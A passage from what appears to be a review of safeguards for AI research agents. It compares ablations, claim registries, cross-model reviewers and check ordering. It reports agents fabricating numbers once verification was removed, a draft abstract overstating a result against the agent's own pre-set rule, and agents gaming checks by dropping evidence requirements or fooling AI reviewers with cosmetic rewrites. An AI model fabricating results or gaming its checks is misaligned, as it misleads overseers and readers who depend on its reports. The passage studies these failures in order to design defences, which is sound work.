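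The scores also seem to come from the system's own final quality check, since the paper's case study quotes scores from that check. CoPilot was one of the modes that received guidance at that stage. Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. CoPilot has 19 interventions in the text but six in the table. An extension to 20 tasks in physics, biology and statistics has a reported overall score of 0.867, but the averages for the three fields imply about 0.70.

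### Removing one part at a time

The ablations used the same ten topics without human guidance. Each version of the system had three attempts per topic, and Liu and colleagues kept the highest-scoring one. This selection probably raises the results in every row. They then checked the selected papers by hand for fabricated numbers.

| Version | Papers completed (of 10) | Mean score | Accepted | Fabricated numbers |
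|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 | 5.62 | 3 | No |
| No debate | 10 | 4.25 | 1 | No |
| No repair loop | 6 | 4.83 | 1 | No |
| No lessons from earlier runs | 9 | 5.14 | 2 | No |
| No verification | 10 | 5.48 | 5 | Yes |
| No debate or repair loop | 4 | 3.47 | 0 | No |

Debate affected the score most, and the repair loop had the largest effect on whether the agent finished. Removing verification barely changed the score and raised acceptances from three to five, but three of those five papers contained values that no experiment had produced. The scores alone therefore did not reflect the benefit of verification.

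Liu and colleagues also argue that the parts reinforce each other, because removing debate and repair together does more damage than the two separate removals suggest. This is true of completion, where the system lost six topics instead of the four those removals suggest. But the score fell by 2.15 points, almost exactly the sum of the separate losses (1.37 and 0.79 points, or 2.16 in total).

*YouRA* (2026) reports four ablations of another research agent. Each one lowered the overall score from a panel of four AI judges, but the differences do not establish which part matters most.

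The registry does not catch every faulty result. On the cross-validation topic, the fully automatic run compared eight strategies and recorded exactly zero bias for all of them. A program flagged the identical results, but the run continued, and the registry accepted the zeros because the experiments really had produced them. In CoPilot mode, the agent was given scripted guidance to check that the strategies gave different results, and the paper's score rose from 4 to 8. If the researchers wrote that guidance after seeing the automatic run fail, the comparison overstates what a supervisor would have caught.

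A registry of numbers also can't check whether a paper describes its method accurately. In the ScientistOne audit, the method description matched the code in few of AutoResearchClaw's papers.

### Other models before and after the experiment

Fujimura had GPT-6.1 Sol propose the questions, do the research and write the papers, and used two other models to check its work. Before the main experiments, GPT-6 Astra criticized GPT-6.1 Sol's five top-ranked questions without seeing their order. After the first draft, Claude Opus 5.5 reran the study from its records and wrote a review, and GPT-6.1 Sol then revised the paper. Only Claude came from a different developer than GPT-6.1 Sol. Fujimura reported all five runs rather than only the best.

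The critic raised 21 to 26 points per run. Its criticism never changed the agent's choice of question, but it changed the measurements or comparisons every time. In a study of crop diversity in Switzerland, the agent had planned to calibrate and test its estimates against the same map, so both steps would have shared the map's errors. After the criticism, it switched to farmers' crop declarations. The reviewer later objected that the agent had used the same declarations both as the ground truth and as the labels for its simulated audits.

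Claude reproduced the numbers in all five first drafts but still asked for major revisions to four of them, mainly because of how they interpreted the results. One study tested whether numerical summaries of satellite images help to match similar wetlands. The agent had planned a control with scrambled summaries, and these changed the result about as much as the real ones did. Before seeing the results, the agent had also written a rule for qualifying the claim of improvement. The draft's abstract ignored this rule and presented the improvement anyway, but the reviewer could compare the abstract with the rule. The final paper reported that the agent had not established any improvement due to the satellite data.

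For an outside assessment, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder each read every final paper twice, without the code, data or logs. Their average scores were 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10, which is roughly workshop level or slightly below. These scores are weak evidence of whether the results are correct. Fujimura did not test a version without the critic or the reviewer, so the study does not measure how much either one improved the papers.

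Claude could rerun the studies because the agent had kept complete records. *XScientist* (Luo, 2026) describes a version-controlled record for this purpose, which stores hypotheses, failed attempts, results and claims as linked entries. A correction adds an entry and leaves the old one in place. Luo damaged copies of 20 sound records in six ways, making 120 damaged copies. Rerunning the code missed an extra line that left the result unchanged. Comparing hashes caught that line but missed broken links between entries. Together, the checks caught all 120 copies. Ordinary Git also caught them all, but it shows only which files changed, not which rule the change broke.

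### A confounder that passes the checks

Suppose the hospital in the blood pressure study runs a diet and exercise clinic, and the clinic's doctors prescribe the drug more often than their colleagues do. Patients on the drug end up with systolic pressure 6 mmHg lower than other patients, but diet and exercise account for 5 mmHg of the difference (these numbers are invented). Attendance is an *unmeasured confounder*. It affects both who gets the drug and how far blood pressure falls, and the analysis cannot adjust for it because the database does not record who attended.

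A tracing program finds the 6 in the results file, under systolic pressure, and certifies it. Rerunning the script gives 6 again. A new agent that rebuilds the study from its description gets about the same answer because it uses the same data. A replay correction changes nothing because the agent froze its plan before seeing any outcomes. The plan adjusts for everything relevant in the database, which is all that CONFIRM's confound gate can require. Even a study at a second hospital would give a similar result if that hospital had a similar clinic.

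Two AI reviewers from different developers might both write that an unmeasured confounder could explain the result. The same is true of almost any study without random assignment, so the comment doesn't help distinguish a flawed paper from a sound one. If the paper already mentions the limitation, both reviewers may well approve it.

A doctor from the hospital who read the plan might know about the clinic and object. An analyst could also test an outcome that the drug should not affect, such as body weight. If patients on the drug also lost weight, something other than the drug is probably affecting the results. A trial that assigned the drug at random would give a much firmer answer.

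Misattribution is far easier to stop. If the agent reports a 6 mmHg drop in diastolic pressure as a drop in systolic pressure, rerunning the script won't reveal the error, because it still produces a 6. But a registry sorted by outcome has no 6 under systolic pressure, so the program rejects the claim almost instantly.

### Which safeguards catch which failures

In this table, "most", "some" and "no" are rough judgments of how many failures of each type a safeguard catches. T means a test or documented case supports the entry, and A means only argument supports it.

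| Failure | Claim tracing | Rerunning the code | AI review with code | Replay correction | Frozen plan | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated number | Most, T | Some, A | Most, T | No, A | No, A | Some, T |
| Misattributed number | Most, T | Some, T | Some, T | No, A | No, A | Some, T |
| Method differs from code | Some, T | No, T | Some, T | No, A | Some, T | Some, T |
| Bug or bad data | No, T | No, T | Some, T | No, A | No, A | Some, T |
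| Selective analysis | No, A | No, A | Some, T | Most, T | Most, A | Some, T |
| Conclusion too strong | No, T | No, T | Some, T | No, A | Some, T | Some, T |
| Unmeasured confounder | No, A | No, A | Some, A | No, A | No, A | Some, A |

Cross-model review has no column because most tests of it measured how many more errors a second model finds, not which kinds. Frozen plans get an A for selective analysis because the best evidence comes from clinical trials run by people.

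The safeguards also depend on each other. If an agent leaves no log, tracing fails, a reviewer loses most of the evidence, and a person has nothing to audit.

### Why miss rates do not multiply

If three checks each miss half of all errors, 12.5% get past all three when the misses are independent, but more get through when the checks tend to miss the same errors. Suppose 40% of the errors are design flaws that none of the checks can detect. Each check must then catch five-sixths of the other errors to miss only half overall. Even if the checks are fully independent on those other errors, 40.3% of all errors get through. The earlier formula for correlated misses describes the same problem for two reviewers.

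In *VeriLoop*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran scripted checks and AI reviewers on the same 16 folders of agents' work, seven of which had a known defect. The scripts missed two defects and Claude Sonnet missed one. If these misses were independent, about 4% of defects would escape both, but one of the seven (14%) did. In that case, an agent's program had divided by the wrong sample size, so the logged values were wrong and the report matched them. One defect is too few to estimate a correlation, but scripts that compare a report with its log will miss any error that the report copies from the log.

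False alarms also add up when safeguards are combined. Codex, another of the reviewers, found all seven defects and raised no false alarms. When the scripts could also block work, they caught no more defects and stopped two of the nine sound folders. This result depends on how one of those two folders is labelled. Yang and colleagues first counted it as defective, because it contained a confidence interval missing from the logs, and relabelled it after an audit. Under the original label, the scripts caught a defect that Codex missed.

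The credit each check gets also depends on when it runs. In *Spark-to-Paper*, Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted 36 unsupported claims in the source material for an agent's papers and added safeguards one at a time.

| Safeguards | Claims detected (of 36) | Added cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Single draft | 5 | – |
| Plus gates | 25 | $5.30 |
| Plus self-review | 29 | $0.60 |
| Plus adversarial review | 33 | $1.60 |

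Adversarial review, in which separate sessions try to find fault with the paper, caught four of the seven claims that were still undetected when it ran. If it had run first, it might have caught many of the claims credited to the gates. About 74% of the issues it raised were real.

Safeguards can miss errors even when they are carefully combined. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes studies with preregistered plans, scripted gates and a reviewer from another developer that reran the analysis. The reviewer corrected several results, but at least one error got past both the gates and the review.

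### When the check becomes the target

AutoResearchClaw's acceptance rate rose when Liu and colleagues removed verification. A developer who tuned the system for acceptance would therefore have a reason to weaken verification, and an agent trained to raise its acceptance rate could learn to fabricate.

AI reviewers are easy to fool. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI review systems accepted up to 82% of the papers that agents wrote without doing any experiments. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes how cosmetic rewrites, which cost about $0.25 per paper, raised AI reviewers' scores.

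One precaution is to include a reviewer whose feedback the agent never sees. In one condition of *AppliedScientist* (2026), the agent revised its papers without seeing the main reviewer's comments or scores. With ScientistTwo, a separate reviewer cast doubt on the second round of revision. A hidden reviewer may still share the visible one's preferences, so higher scores from both would not prove that the science improved.

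An agent can also pass a scripted check without doing better work, for example by dropping a requirement from its evidence contract, so someone other than the agent should control the rules.

### Which check to run first

Cheap checks that reject a lot of bad work should usually run before expensive ones. Suppose that, out of 100 papers, a script that costs almost nothing rejects 30, an AI reviewer that costs $5 per paper rejects 20 of the other 70, and an expert checks the remaining 50 for $365 each. The total is 70 × $5 + 50 × $365 = $18,600, compared with $36,500 for sending all 100 papers to the expert. The rejection rates and the $5 are invented. The saving is real only if the first two checks are usually right, or if the agent can repair the rejected papers cheaply.

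*CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) describes a workflow in which scripts run first and no model may overrule them. A model from another developer then reviews the work, and disputes that remain unresolved after three rounds go to a person. *Beyond the Text* (2026) also works in sequence, matching claims to code before running anything and using the matches to decide what to run.

In 18 new runs that Yang and colleagues judged sound, their checks for suspicious code raised no serious false alarms, but their number checks wrongly flagged two reports. The team therefore recommends letting only the code checks block, and passing the number warnings to the AI reviewer. None of the 18 runs contained a defect of the type under test, so it is unknown what share of such defects the checks would catch in new work.

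Human review of the plan should come early, as an exception to the rule of running the least demanding checks first, because later checks can't supply a missing comparison group. AutoResearchClaw's Post-Experiment mode produced only six usable papers out of ten, partly because guidance given after the experiments couldn't supply evidence they had failed to produce. Replay correction belongs near the end, since hundreds of replays are worth running only if a claim has passed every other check and its p-value matters.

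The checks that use few resources also need to run again after every revision, because a rewritten sentence can introduce a new error. Fujimura's agent revised all five papers in response to Claude's reviews, but Claude did not review the final versions.
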